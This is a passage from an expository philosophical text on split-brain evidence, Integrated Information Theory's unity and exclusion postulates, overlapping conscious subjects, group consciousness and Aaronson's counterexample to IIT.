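*Split brain* (Pinto, Neville and colleagues, 2017) challenged the classic findings. The researchers tested two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut. As expected, neither could compare stimuli on the left with stimuli on the right. But both could detect a stimulus anywhere in the visual field and recognise its location, orientation and identity well above chance, whether they answered with the left hand, with the right hand or aloud. On the classic account, they should be unable to report anything on the left aloud or with the right hand. How they answered made no difference, even on trials where they were confident. The researchers concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious perceiver.

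In *Unifying control over the body* (2018), Volz, Hillyard, Gazzaniga and colleagues reply that information could have reached the answering hand or voice without any unified perceiver. One possibility is cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere gives the other a hint through the body, perhaps with a slight movement of the eyes or face. A patient known as LB could name digits from 2 to 9 flashed to his right hemisphere, but took longer for larger digits. He said he counted silently until one number stood out. In simpler tests with two possible numbers, he and another patient answered 200 to 300 milliseconds more slowly when the number appeared on the left. Pinto's group pointed out that in their test of location, the patients' hands showed no significant delay. Volz and colleagues answer that the patients had many years to practise, and that the 2017 paper gives no reaction times for spoken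 answers.

Volz and colleagues also note that each hemisphere can control the hand on its own side in simple tasks such as pointing, so a correct answer from the "wrong" hand may involve no transfer between the hemispheres. When a patient known as JW saw "bow" on one side and "arrow" on the other, he drew a bow and arrow with his left hand, as though he had combined the words. When the words were "hot" and "dog", he drew a fire and then a dog, never a hot dog.

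Cross-cueing complicates the use of the Unity Postulate to count conscious fields. Volz and colleagues present it as an alternative to a single consciousness, but a twitch that one hemisphere produces and the other detects is a connection like any other in a causal graph. A round trip at LB's speed would take 400 to 600 milliseconds, around the upper limit of Sendall's window. A practised patient might be faster, in which case the hemispheres would share a strongly connected component even if a surgeon had cut every fibre between them.

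Some experiments suggest that the two hemispheres can work as separate observers. In a 1985 study that Volz and colleagues cite, split-brain patients remembered two sequences of patterns, one on each side, and matched either to a later example, while people with intact brains couldn't remember both. In a 1994 study, patients found a target about twice as fast when the display was divided between the two sides, but dividing it didn't help healthy people.

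de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, brought members of both camps together. They agree that the operation causes a broad loss of integration, and that some functions, including the control of action, seem to remain unified. They disagree about the mechanism. Evidence accumulates slowly because there are few patients, and University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017) quotes Pinto as saying that their number is falling rapidly.

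The most recent tests favour the classic account. The Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026) summarises talks from both sides. Miller reports that several patients from a newer group in Bielefeld, Germany, showed no sign of unified control when they did a version of Pinto's task with eye tracking. Edward de Haan, a co-author of the 2017 paper, presents its findings again but now concludes only that the cut does not necessarily create two agents, whereas the paper's abstract denies that it creates two perceivers.

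### A centimetre of fibres

*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes four of the Bielefeld patients. In three of them the cut was complete. In the fourth, BT, the surgeon stopped early because an artery was becoming congested, and left about a centimetre of the splenium, the back part of the callosum. Anatomists associate the splenium with vision, so the researchers expected BT to combine visual information across his hemispheres, but not information from touch. They compared uncrossed trials, in which the same hemisphere received the information and gave the answer, with crossed trials, in which the hemispheres had to share it. No patient made more than one mistake in the uncrossed version of any task in the table below, which gives the results for the crossed versions.

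| Crossed task | BT (1 cm left) | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count fingers seen on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | not tested |
| Show on one hand where the other was touched | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Name an object held in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

BT showed no disconnection in any task. TJ, whose corpus callosum was completely cut, insisted that she felt nothing when the experimenter put an object in her left hand, so the experimenter abandoned the test after one trial. Yet she could point out exactly where someone had touched that hand, as long as she answered with the same hand. When she tried to copy patterns with coloured blocks, her right hand couldn't even arrange four blocks in a square, and she said there was something wrong with her vision. Her left hand then copied most of the patterns quickly.

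There were very few trials, and NR, another patient with a complete cut, doesn't fit the pattern neatly. He named three of five objects in his left hand, when guessing would be expected to get one right, and he copied block patterns perfectly with both hands. The contrast between BT and the others is large enough to hold despite these problems, but it depends on one patient.

Brain scans support it. Santander, Bekir and colleagues, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025), measured functional connectivity, the extent to which activity in different regions rises and falls together. Patients with partial cuts kept widespread connectivity between the hemispheres, including the one with a centimetre of splenium intact. Only complete cuts disrupted connectivity throughout the brain. The group also simulated cuts in models of healthy brains,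 and *Structure-function dependencies in large-scale networks* (2025) reports that the connections beneath the cortex could not sustain widespread coordination alone.

A 2024 study, *Interhemispheric functional connectivity*, found a milder effect, with activity in the primary visual and auditory areas on both sides of the brain in every patient. But activity in two regions can rise and fall together without either region influencing the other, if both respond to the same sounds or receive the same signals from below the cortex.

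These results count against strong connectivity as a guide to how far integration extends. All four Bielefeld patients kept the smaller commissures and the routes beneath the cortex, so each brain very probably forms a single strongly connected component. Yet BT's hemispheres shared everything the researchers tested, while TJ's shared almost nothing. The difference lies in how much information can pass between the hemispheres, which a graph that shows only reachability leaves out.

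Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who has worked with Tononi on IIT, goes further in his 2026 talk. He argues that BT kept a single mind, while complete cuts produce two, and that this fits IIT because the splenium joins the posterior areas where the theory's proponents place the main complex. BT's results could at least have contradicted that anatomical conjecture. They are weak evidence about the predicted sudden split, because behavioural tests measure access and their results come in degrees. Bekir and colleagues cite earlier patients with only the splenium left who had selective disconnections two to six months after surgery, and suggest that BT's brain may have reorganised in the six years before his tests. Under IIT, a patient who can share sights but not touches between the hemispheres must still have exactly one field or exactly two, and the test results alone do not show which.

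### One field, two, or one that moves

The case for two fields is an inference to the best explanation. The hemispheres exchange little information, each can guide intelligent action on its own, and the alternative accounts also have problems. Critics argue that two independent streams of consciousness should interfere with each other, yet patients live ordinary lives, show little sign of interference outside the laboratory, and seem unaware of any conflict. Defenders reply that when a person is free to move, both hemispheres usually receive the same information, since turning the head brings an object from one side of the visual field to the other. The two streams would then have similar contents and seldom disagree.

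Anyone who believes that a split-brain patient has one conscious field across both hemispheres has to explain why the patient can't compare a shape on the left with one on the right. Tim Bayne and David Chalmers once argued that people experience more than they can access. People who glimpse a grid of letters, for example, seem to see more of them than they can report, so two experiences could be unified without being available together. Bayne later gave up this argument. Failures of access are the strongest behavioural evidence of divided experience, and a theorist who sets them aside has very little evidence left.

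Bayne now favours the switch model, in which a single conscious field moves between the hemispheres as they compete for attention. One hemisphere can become unresponsive to a stimulus when the other takes control. But Christopher Hill objects that attending to one spot mostly suppresses nearby spots on the same side, which involves competition within a hemisphere rather than between the two. The model also has to explain why a patient never notices the conflict between what the two hemispheres took in, which Bayne admits is its most serious problem.

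IIT's proponents would find the switch model hard to accept. Separated hemispheres do not overlap, so if each is a complex, both are subjects. On IIT, silent neurons can contribute to experience, so a hemisphere that lost a competition for attention would stay conscious unless its neurons also became unable to respond, as they do in deep sleep.

Other views hold that the number of fields changes with circumstances. A patient has two in the laboratory and one in ordinary life, when movement and sensation link the hemispheres through the body. Susan Hurley proposed a version of this view, and Peter Godfrey-Smith has defended it with evidence from animals. Large direct connections between the hemispheres occur only in placental mammals. Birds have fewer connections and reptiles and fish fewest, yet most of these animals behave as single agents. Godfrey-Smith infers that loops through action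 can unify a mind. Bayne and the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter object that the senses and muscles form the boundary of the mind, so signals that pass through them can't join its parts. The Unity Postulate gives no reason to draw the boundary there, as the driver's loop through the car showed. But anyone who accepts Hurley's loops needs to explain why they join a patient's hemispheres but not two people in conversation.

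### Partial unity

Suppose the patient who sees TAX with one hemisphere and ABLE with the other is also afraid. The fear depends on structures beneath the cortex that the surgeon left alone. According to the partial unity model, the patient has one fear and experiences it together with TAX and together with ABLE, but never experiences TAX and ABLE together. The model easily accommodates the mixed evidence, because the hemispheres can share more in one setting than in another. It also means that phenomenal unity is not transitive, because one experience can be unified with a second, and the second with a third, without the first being unified with the third.

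If two parts of a brain each share a strongly connected component with a third part, they are in the same component as each other. Let L be the part that supports the sight of TAX, R the part that supports ABLE, and H the structure that supports the fear. If H exchanges signals with both L and R, then L and R can reach each other through H, so all three are in one component. If H exchanges signals only with L, the fear can share a field with TAX but not with ABLE. If H sends signals to both and receives none, it shares a component with neither. H cannot share one component with L and a different one with R, because components never overlap. The same is true of any criterion that sorts the parts of a brain into separate sets.

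The postulate is compatible with this, since it states only a necessary condition. Two overlapping fields, one supported by L and H and the other by R and H, could both lie inside a large component that contains all three. But the boundary of the component would then not be the boundary of either field.

The round-trip version of the postulate does better because its time limit permits overlapping fields where strong connectivity alone would merge them. Suppose a signal takes 300 milliseconds to go from L to H and back, and the same from R to H and back, and that L and R communicate only through H. A return trip between L and R then takes 600 milliseconds. With an integration window of 500 milliseconds, L and H can share a field, and so can R and H, but no field can contain all three. Real brains may not have such timings. If crossing between the hemispheres takes only 36 to 61 milliseconds,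 as the button-pressing data suggest, both hemispheres fit easily within the window. Sendall's kernels could also overlap, but if L is adequate for consciousness without H, the smallest adequate structure excludes H and the fear belongs to neither field.

IIT's exclusion postulate forbids complexes from overlapping, so H can belong to at most one of the two. Tononi's 2004 paper attributes shared emotion to common input from below the cortex. On the current theory, each hemisphere would then have its own fear. Defenders of two streams also use this duplication reply. Bayne objects that we tell experiences apart by their subject, content and time, so one subject can't have two identical fears at once. This objection is much weaker against IIT, because the theory counts two complexes as two subjects. Schechter similarly holds that a split-brain patient is one person with two minds. She also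 questions whether emotion depends only on structures beneath the cortex. If it doesn't, the evidence for a shared fear is weaker than it looks.

Critics of partial unity often say that nobody can imagine what it would be like. Schechter, who rejects the model on other grounds, thinks this objection would also rule out two separate streams of consciousness, which few people think are impossible. There is no single point of view from which to imagine either case.

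The ordinary notion of unity does not require separate sets either. In *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (2023), Kleiner and Ludwig represent unity as a collection of sets, each made up of contents that a person experiences together. In vision, each region of the scene is such a set, and regions can overlap or contain one another. Kleiner and Ludwig think the whole experience is arguably always one of these sets, which a believer in partial unity would deny. But their mathematics allows the other sets to overlap.

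### From unified experience to integrated brain

The Unity Postulate rests on the claim that a unified experience needs parts that influence one another, and IIT's proponents offer the most explicit argument for it. Tononi and Boly ask whether one person could have the left side of an experience while someone else has the right side. They find this inconceivable and conclude that every conceivable experience is a whole.

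The conclusion is safe, but it reflects how we count experiences. If nobody experiences the left and right sides together, we say that there are two experiences, each a whole. This doesn't determine how many experiences there are in a given brain. Under partial unity, each experience is also a whole: the patient experiences TAX with fear and ABLE with fear, and the fear is common to both. The integration axiom leaves open whether two wholes can share a part in this way.

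A stronger claim, which philosophers call the Unity Thesis, is that all the experiences a subject has at one time must be unified with one another. This would have consequences for split-brain patients, but it is far from self-evident. Even Bayne, its best-known defender, treats it as a biological necessity, a fact about how human beings are designed, whereas an axiom of IIT has to hold for every conceivable experience. Introspection can't easily show that the thesis holds that widely, because it may miss disunity or may itself unify whatever it inspects. TJ's speaking hemisphere, for example, did not know what her left hand could feel and confidently reported that the hand felt nothing.

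In *On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness* (2018), Bayne questions both whether the axioms are self-evident truths about consciousness and whether they place any substantial constraint on its physical basis. The paper became the subject of a symposium on The Brains Blog. The theory's proponents offer the postulates as a good explanation of the axioms, but *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time* (2024) reports that Bayne questions whether they are the best one.

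IIT's proponents have met the first doubt partly by narrowing the axiom. *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem* (2025) explains that an experience can feel chaotic or fragmented without contradicting the axiom, and can include unrelated things such as a chair and a piece of music, so long as the subject has them in one experience. But a theorist can learn less about brains from an axiom that allows more kinds of experience. Proponents have also been less certain than the word "axiom" suggests. In a 2015 paper also called *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch left open whether their five axioms were valid, complete and independent.

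Their answer to the second doubt depends on defining physical existence as cause–effect power. On that definition, the physical counterpart of a unified experience can only be a unified set of causal powers, and cutting the system is the natural way to test for it. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, had already classed the postulates as assumptions about the physical world. The step is therefore a proposal about how to translate a fact about experience into a fact about brains, and its merit depends on the explanations it yields.

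Michael Tye offers a rival explanation in which the unity of experience lies in its content. On his view, Mary's experience is one because it represents the protesters, the song and the warm wheel in a single encompassing content. A network in which signals only travel forward could have a final stage whose state depends on all three and so represents them together, yet the network's φs would be zero and its parts would lie in different SCCs. Similarly, a television shows one picture, although the light from each pixel has no effect on the next.

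IIT's proponents have a good reply to the television example: the picture is unified only for someone watching it. Experience exists for its own subject, so a unity that depends on an outside observer doesn't help explain it. The reply is weaker against Tye, who can say that the final stage of the network belongs to the subject, and that an experience is mine because of how the rest of me uses it. The proponents then have to insist that a state can't exist for a system unless the system acts on itself, but this is the requirement of two-way influence that they set out to justify.

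## Two brains joined by a cable: the rule against overlapping subjects

Suppose a surgeon joins the brains of two people, Ann and Ben, with a cable, adding one fibre at a time. The first fibre lets Ann's brain influence Ben's. Once another fibre carries signals back, the two brains form one strongly connected component (SCC), and the Unity Postulate allows, but doesn't require, a single conscious field to cover both. It may have allowed one even before the operation, since two people in conversation already influence each other in both directions. Under IIT, the number of subjects is definite at every stage. Ann and Ben remain two subjects until the φs of the joined brains exceeds the φs of each brain alone, and then a single subject replaces them.

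### From two subjects to one

Suppose Ann's brain has a φs of 12 and Ben's a φs of 10, and each pair of fibres, one running each way, adds 0.001 to the φs of the joined brains, measured by what they lose when the cable is cut. At 10,001 pairs, the whole has a φs of 10.001, which is more than Ben's brain, but Ann and Ben are both still subjects. Ann's brain has the highest φs, so it excludes the larger system that contains it, and Ben's brain remains a subject because it doesn't overlap hers. The whole ties with Ann's brain at 12,000 pairs. With one more pair it has the highest φs, so Ann and Ben both cease to be subjects.

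This assumes that the cable is always the weakest point and that each brain's own score stays the same. In an exact calculation, the scores of the parts usually change too. The two rings of three units, linked in both directions, are small enough to calculate exactly. A and D each copy the other ring for an adjustable share of the time and their own ring for the rest.

| Share copied from the other ring | φs of each ring | φs of all six units | Subjects |
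|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4496 | 0.0167 | two |
| 50% | 0.1009 | 0.0832 | two |
| 54% | 0.0913 | 0.0907 | two |
| 55% | 0.0890 | 0.0926 | one |

Between 54 and 55 per cent, the number of subjects falls from two to one. The highest φs in the network barely changes, and the probability of any unit's next state shifts by less than a percentage point, so an engineer watching the units would see nothing unusual at the switch. Tononi and Koch predict the reverse, a change from one subject to two, as the corpus callosum weakens.

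### Twins joined at the thalamus

Nobody has cabled two adult brains together, but craniopagus twins, who are joined at the head, are in rare cases born with connected brains. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in British Columbia in 2006, have a bridge of tissue between their thalami. The journalist Susan Dominus described them in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2011. Their family believed that each could see through the other's eyes. When the twins were small, their neurosurgeon flashed a light at one while the other's eyes were covered, and recorded a response over the visual cortex of the twin who couldn't see it. He got the same result when he swapped the twins' roles, but he did not publish these findings. The girls also had different tastes. One liked ketchup, and the other tried to scrape it off her own tongue when only her sister was eating it.

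If signals cross the bridge in both directions, the twins' brains form one strongly connected component, and the Unity Postulate permits a single field. The ketchup story counts against a single field, because one twin enjoyed a taste that the other wanted to be rid of. IIT probably implies two subjects, because the bridge links the two cortices only through the thalami. For each cortex, it is therefore a long loop that leaves the main complex and returns, and Tononi and Boly expect such loops to be easy to cut.

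The harder question is whether the two subjects overlap. A single experience of ketchup may belong to both girls, or each may have her own, with a common cause. The exclusion postulate rules out any shared unit, so the taste must occur twice, just as a split-brain patient's fear must. Both girls would react in either case, so their reactions can't settle the question. The case does show that the question arises for real people, and that ordinary assumptions about where one person's experience stops don't answer it.

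### Is the United States conscious?

Two people who talk to each other are joined by a much weaker link. According to *Consciousness*, they form a system with some integrated information, but far less than either brain, so there is nothing it is like to be the pair. Tononi and Koch illustrate this with five small interacting complexes. By the theory's older measure, Φ, each has a value of 0.19 and the larger system only 0.03, so the larger system does not count as a complex. Tononi and Koch draw the same conclusion about the citizens of the United States.

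Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that a theorist can so easily dismiss the idea that the United States is conscious. *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (Schwitzgebel 2014) begins with two invented species. "Supersquids" think with nerve centres spread over a thousand detachable limbs, which stay in contact by light signals while they roam the sea. "Antheads" look like woolly mammoths, and ten million insects in their heads and humps do the work of neurons. Both species talk, trade and argue about philosophy as people do. A materialist, who thinks that consciousness depends on how matter is organised, would find it hard to deny that they are conscious. If they are, a conscious being can be in scattered pieces or have animals as parts.

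The United States also has scattered parts that are animals, and they exchange a great deal of information. A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections between neurons. The country has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells per eye, and they spend most of their time in surroundings made by people. Schwitzgebel calculates that if only one part in 300 of the stimulation of these cells counts as communication between people, the total is again about 10¹⁴. The country also pursues goals, responds to threats and describes itself, arguably with as much sophistication as a rabbit. He challenges materialists to find a plausible criterion for consciousness that includes rabbits and aliens but excludes the United States, though he does not conclude that the country is conscious.

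One way to meet the challenge is an anti-nesting principle, which forbids a conscious thing from having conscious parts, or parts of a certain kind. In 1965 Hilary Putnam ruled out swarms of bees that feel pain by stipulating that nothing that feels pain can have parts that feel pain. François Kammerer has proposed a more careful version, which depends on how the conscious parts function within the group. Schwitzgebel questions whether Kammerer's principle excludes the groups that actually exist in his reply, *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*

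Unlike Putnam's rule, IIT's doesn't always favour the parts. If an anthead's colony had a higher φs than any insect in it, the colony would be the subject and the insects would not be. If every insect had a higher φs than the colony, the anthead would have no experience, even if it could discuss Shakespeare intelligently. Schwitzgebel finds it obscure why the anthead's experience should depend on facts about its insects, and IIT's proponents have to answer with a general argument for exclusion.

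### The grounds for exclusion

The argument starts from the axiom that every experience is definite, meaning that it contains exactly what it contains. Tononi and Boly defend the axiom by pointing out that anyone who tries to imagine an experience with less or more in it imagines a different one, which is also definite.

Proponents turn this into a rule about brains with the principle of maximal existence, which holds that "what exists is what exists the most". Under this principle, if several candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest φs exists as a subject. The theorist then sets that system's units aside and repeats the procedure on the rest until every unit belongs to exactly one complex. In Tononi and Boly's account, the excluded systems may still be "extrinsic entities", such as a human body, which is real for whoever observes it but does not exist for itself.

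The theory's proponents also use the principle to decide which cause and which effect a system's state specifies, and at what grain to describe the system, so they did not introduce it only to rule out group minds.

*Consciousness* adds an argument about causation. If a neuron helps specify causes and effects within one complex, and an overlapping complex also counts its contribution, the theorist has counted the same difference twice. Tononi has also appealed to Occam's razor, the advice not to suppose more things than an explanation needs. On this argument, one cause–effect structure is enough, and overlapping ones would make no further difference.

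### Does a definite experience exclude others?

Several philosophers find this defence unconvincing, including Tim Bayne, whose 2018 paper questions the foundations of IIT's axioms. Moon (2019) also finds the relation between the exclusion axiom and the exclusion postulate unclear. The axiom describes each experience, but the postulate limits how many there are. Suppose that Ann's whole brain has an experience of a street with music, and part of it has an experience of the street alone. Each experience contains exactly what it contains, so both satisfy the axiom.

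In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch stated the axiom as the claim that no other experiences, with less or more content, are superimposed on the one a person has. That claim would support the postulate, but it is not self-evident. In *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, Blackmon (2021) argues that introspection can't establish it. Someone who finds only one experience learns that she isn't having any others, but this is no evidence that nothing else in her head is having one. Many overlapping subjects might each look inward and conclude that they were alone. The later wording, that each experience is definite, avoids this objection but no longer implies that there is only one.

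A proponent can reply that the axiom was never meant to rule out overlapping subjects by itself, since the principle of maximal existence links it to the physical world. The reply then depends on that principle, which Tononi and Boly apply whenever there is a choice among several possibilities. But overlapping systems present a choice only if at most one of them can be a subject, which is the point in dispute. The argument about double counting is meant to show that only one can be, but it isn't strong enough. Blackmon observes that a thing can have mass, volume, temperature and charge while its parts have them too. Weighing a table and then its left half counts mass twice only if we add the two figures together.

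Occam's razor does not settle the matter either. Allowing overlap means accepting many more subjects, but one kind of fact, the system's own organisation, explains them all. Blackmon replies to Tononi that exclusion has its own drawback, because it makes a system's experience depend on its surroundings as well. Schwitzgebel adds that it is unclear which entities are "unnecessary" when some are parts of others. Believing in a proton and an electron doesn't make the hydrogen atom they form superfluous.

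### One more ballot

Schwitzgebel raises a different objection by imagining a very large election. With enough voters and ballot measures, organised in the right way, the φs of the electorate might exceed that of a human brain. Because the rule against overlapping subjects depends only on which φs is higher, one extra vote, such as a mail-in ballot discovered by a clerk, would at some point make every voter in the country lose consciousness. They would all go on talking, working and insisting that they were conscious, because nothing inside their heads would have changed.

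IIT's proponents reply that real electorates come nowhere near this point, because the links between people are far too weak and noisy. They are also willing to accept the consequence, since a threshold in φs implies a sudden change somewhere and they already predict one for the corpus callosum. They accept, too, that behaviour is no guide to experience in unfamiliar systems, because a network whose signals only travel forward could imitate a person and have a φs of zero.

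The second reply is more problematic than it may seem. IIT rests on what adults report about their experiences, and in the election case the same brains produce the same reports whether or not anybody is having an experience. The exclusion postulate can therefore change the facts about experience without changing the evidence on which the theory rests. Reports can still be useful evidence in the laboratory, where nobody is part of a giant electorate. Schwitzgebel (2012) argues in *Why Tononi Should Allow That Conscious Entities Can Have Conscious Parts* that the rule exchanges one set of counterintuitive results for another. It also conflicts with a widely held materialist principle that beings alike in behaviour, self-report, sophistication and evolutionary history should not differ radically in whether they are conscious.

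### Being the tallest person in the room

The ballot case depends on a comparison between a brain and something outside it. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch turns this into a general problem in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?* (2019). A property is intrinsic if a thing's having it doesn't consist, even partly, in facts about other things. Height is intrinsic, but being the tallest person in the room is not, because you can lose that property without changing at all if a taller person walks in. Consciousness seems to be intrinsic. A lack of oxygen in the room can end it, but only by damaging the brain. Under IIT, however, being a subject means having the highest φs of any overlapping system, which is no more intrinsic than being the tallest person in the room.

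Mørch imagines wiring brains one after another into a grid. IIT implies that φs in certain grids grows with the number of elements, so the φs of such a grid would slowly rise. Perhaps when the trillionth brain joined, the grid's φs would exceed that of any single brain, and all the brains would stop being subjects at once, including those too far away for any signal to have reached them. Tononi told her that noise in the connections would eventually stop φs from rising, so the grid might never exceed a single brain's φs. She answers that a noiseless grid still seems possible in principle, and that the same thing could happen in practice to simpler elements with lower φs than a brain.

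The distance is less alarming than it looks. If a taller person enters at one end of a very large hall, someone at the other end who had been the tallest instantly no longer is, though nothing has travelled between them. Mørch thinks that people who find the grid especially strange may be confusing this kind of dependence with causation at a distance. She also argues that the result doesn't conflict with the axiom of intrinsicality, which requires an experience to exist for its subject, because a system can exist for itself while depending on its relations to other things.

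She then shows that the problem is not peculiar to IIT. Almost any theory of consciousness must give up one of three claims:

- **Intrinsicality:** a system's being conscious doesn't consist, even partly, in facts about its surroundings.
- **Non-overlap:** no two subjects share any of their parts.
- **Reductionism:** consciousness consists of simpler, more basic properties.

In global workspace theory, for example, removing one neuron from a workspace usually leaves a slightly smaller workspace. Either both are conscious, in which case subjects overlap, or only the largest is, in which case whether a workspace is conscious depends on what surrounds it.

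Sendall's kernel seems to avoid this problem because it is the smallest adequate structure. Being the smallest is intrinsic, since whether a structure contains a smaller adequate one depends only on its own parts. But Mørch objects that a theory of this kind can't explain how consciousness grows. A child's brain acquires more neurons and connections that could add to its experience, while the smallest adequate structure inside it need not change. IIT selects the maximum instead, which allows a subject to expand but makes its existence depend on its surroundings.

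Mørch suggests that IIT should give up reductionism. On the "fusion" view, the simplest physical things have some tiny experience or a forerunner of it, and these merge into one subject when a system reaches the highest φs. The comparison with other systems then causes the subject to exist, and what it causes can still be an intrinsic property. This requires new laws of nature, which most physicalists would reject. IIT already attributes a little experience to very simple systems, so its proponents would find this easier to accept than most.

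The comparison can also end in a tie between two partly overlapping systems, as it did for Ann's brain and the joined pair at 12,000 pairs. A theorist could say that neither is then a subject and that the system with the next highest score is one instead, but Mørch considers such a rule arbitrary. The alternative is to allow a few overlapping subjects in the rare cases of a tie, which someone who objects to overlap on principle can't accept.

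### Two identical systems, one subject

Blackmon sharpens the objection with physical duplicates, which the rings of three units can illustrate. At a share of 55 per cent, the ring of A, B and C is not a subject, because the six-unit network that contains it scores higher. Suppose we build an exact copy of that ring and replace the other ring with a device that plays back the signals A would have received from it. The device receives nothing from the copy, so the two can't form a strongly connected set. The copy's φs is above zero and no larger candidate system contains it, so it is a subject. The two rings have the same parts in the same states and receive the same inputs, yet only the copy has an experience.

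Philosophers use the word "zombie" for a physical duplicate of a conscious being that has no experience, and they usually argue only about whether one is conceivable. Blackmon concludes that under exclusion zombies are physically possible and probably exist, since many simple systems must have duplicates embedded in larger ones. Exclusion also implies that if Ann knows that she is conscious and that IIT is true, she can infer without looking that no system that includes her brain has a higher φs. A duplicate of her brain inside a system with higher φs would reason the same way and be wrong.

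Blackmon also rejects Mørch's solution. Even if having the highest φs only causes consciousness, one duplicate would still be conscious and the other would not. They disagree because they define "intrinsic" differently. Mørch means that an experience doesn't consist even partly in outside facts, while Blackmon means that duplicates must share it.

A defender of IIT can say that many ordinary kinds work like this. All of a house except one brick is not a second house, but the same arrangement of bricks standing alone in a field would be a house. Whether something counts as a whole of its kind often depends on whether it is part of a larger one. The philosopher Ted Sider answered an earlier version of the argument by suggesting that consciousness may not be intrinsic. The reply is coherent, but the comparison with houses is imperfect. The number of houses on a plot depends partly on how we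 choose to count, whereas IIT's proponents hold that an experience exists absolutely, whatever anyone else thinks. It is therefore hard for them to treat the existence of a subject in the same way.

### Without the rule

If proponents dropped exclusion and kept everything else, any system with a φs above zero would be a subject. A network of eight units, all linked to one another in both directions, has 247 sets of two or more units, and every one is strongly connected. A network of 100 such units has more than 10³⁰. Strong connectivity doesn't guarantee a positive φs, but even if most sets failed, an enormous number would remain. The subjects in a human brain would include its present main complex, the same complex without one neuron, the same without two, and so on. The brain would also belong to larger subjects, such as couples, crowds and countries.

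Overlapping subjects are hard to accept. Blackmon quotes the philosopher Peter Unger, who found it "very disturbing" that vastly many individuals might be tasting his chocolate. Trenton Merricks complained that some of the conscious beings in his chair would not survive a haircut, and that his marriage would amount to polygamy. Jonathan Simon has argued that overlap has absurd consequences for ethics. Dropping the rule would also not fully restore intrinsicality, because a system's φs depends on background conditions. Tononi confirmed to Mørch that a change in those conditions alone can alter φs.

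Blackmon thinks some medical evidence favours overlap. In the Wada test, done before certain brain operations, doctors anaesthetise one hemisphere at a time to find out which supports language and memory. One patient remembered looking at an object and having no words for anything. Blackmon argues that the awake hemisphere could notice this loss only if it had already been conscious while it was part of a larger conscious system. If exclusion is true, the awake hemisphere became a subject only when the other went to sleep, and its memories of earlier experience belong to something else.

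The test gives little support to either side. A hemisphere that stores traces of what the whole brain did a minute ago will report a loss whether or not it was a separate subject at the time. IIT's proponents can say that the complex shrank into the waking hemisphere and expanded again afterwards. Blackmon objects that the hemisphere's memories would then be either false or memories of another subject's experience. But people already rely on memories formed when their brains were different, and IIT allows the set of neurons in the main complex to change from moment to moment.

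Much of the case for exclusion is therefore the wish to avoid many overlapping subjects, which is a reason to want the rule but doesn't show that it is true. Fekete and colleagues consider a similar procedure, hotspot analysis, in which a theorist applies a measure of consciousness to every subset of a system and looks for peaks, expecting one in a normal brain and perhaps two in a split brain. They call this "clearly *ad hoc*", because nobody would have grounds to trust it in unfamiliar cases. An appeal to common sense is also weak coming from proponents of IIT, who accept that a light sensor attached to one bit of memory has a trace of experience. Schwitzgebel asks why a little experience should be acceptable in a light sensor but absurd in a group of people.

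There are also modest reasons for the rule. Without it, Mørch notes, IIT has difficulty explaining why people lose consciousness in dreamless sleep, since a sleeping brain still has some integrated information. A proponent would have to say that sleepers have dim experiences and forget them, which is possible but looks ad hoc. Without the rule, the cortex and cerebellum together would also be a subject, with a lower φs, and IIT would no longer imply that the cerebellum lies outside consciousness.

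The content of experience gives another reason for exclusion. In the network of 100 units, about 96 per cent of the possible sets contain between 40 and 60 units. If a brain had that many subjects, a typical one would lack about half the units that support the visual field, and might be expected to see a field full of holes. People find their visual field complete, as exclusion predicts. An advocate of overlap can answer that missing units need not feel like holes, since people do not normally notice the blind spot in each eye. They can also say there is no good reason to assume a person is equally likely to be any of these subjects.

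An experiment would be better than either argument, but the obvious candidate, weakening the callosum, would not settle the question, because the patient's behaviour would change in exactly the same way with or without exclusion. If exclusion holds, one subject suddenly becomes two. If it doesn't, the hemispheres were subjects all along, and the larger subject fades as the traffic between them falls. The choice therefore still depends on how much weight one gives to the principle of maximal existence.

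## A grid of logic gates and a computer simulating a brain

In Schwitzgebel's election, millions of people go on talking and voting after they have lost consciousness. IIT permits this because it makes experience depend on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever the system does. A sheet of simple logic gates can therefore score very high on integration without doing anything intelligent. A computer might do everything a person does and still, by the theory's measure, be many tiny separate systems.

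### Aaronson's polynomial machine

In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist* (2014), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that IIT attributes vast amounts of consciousness to systems that plainly have none. He judged the theory as an answer to what he called the Pretty-Hard Problem of Consciousness, the problem of saying which physical systems are conscious. Because no instrument detects consciousness, he thinks we can test an answer only by checking whether it agrees with common sense where common sense is clear, for example that people are more conscious than DVD players.

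Aaronson used an early version of the theory's measure, Φ. To calculate it, a theorist divides a system into two sets of units, A and B, holds B's present state fixed, picks A's state at random, and measures in bits how much B's next state varies. The theorist then repeats this with A and B swapped and adds the two figures. Φ is the total for the division whose total is lowest relative to the number of units in its smaller set.

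His counterexample is a machine that evaluates polynomials. A miniature version has three units, each holding a whole number from 0 to 6, and its arithmetic wraps round at 7, so that 9 counts as 2. If the units hold a, b and c, their next values are

a + b + c, a + 2b + 4c, and a + 3b + 2c,

which are the values of the polynomial a + bx + cx² at x = 1, 2 and 3. Now separate the first unit from the other two. If b and c are random, the first unit's next value is equally likely to be any of seven numbers, which is 2.81 bits of variation. If a is random, the other two units between them also have seven equally likely next states, for another 2.81 bits. The total is 5.61 bits, and the other two divisions give the same figure. Each side affects the other as much as the smaller side's size allows.

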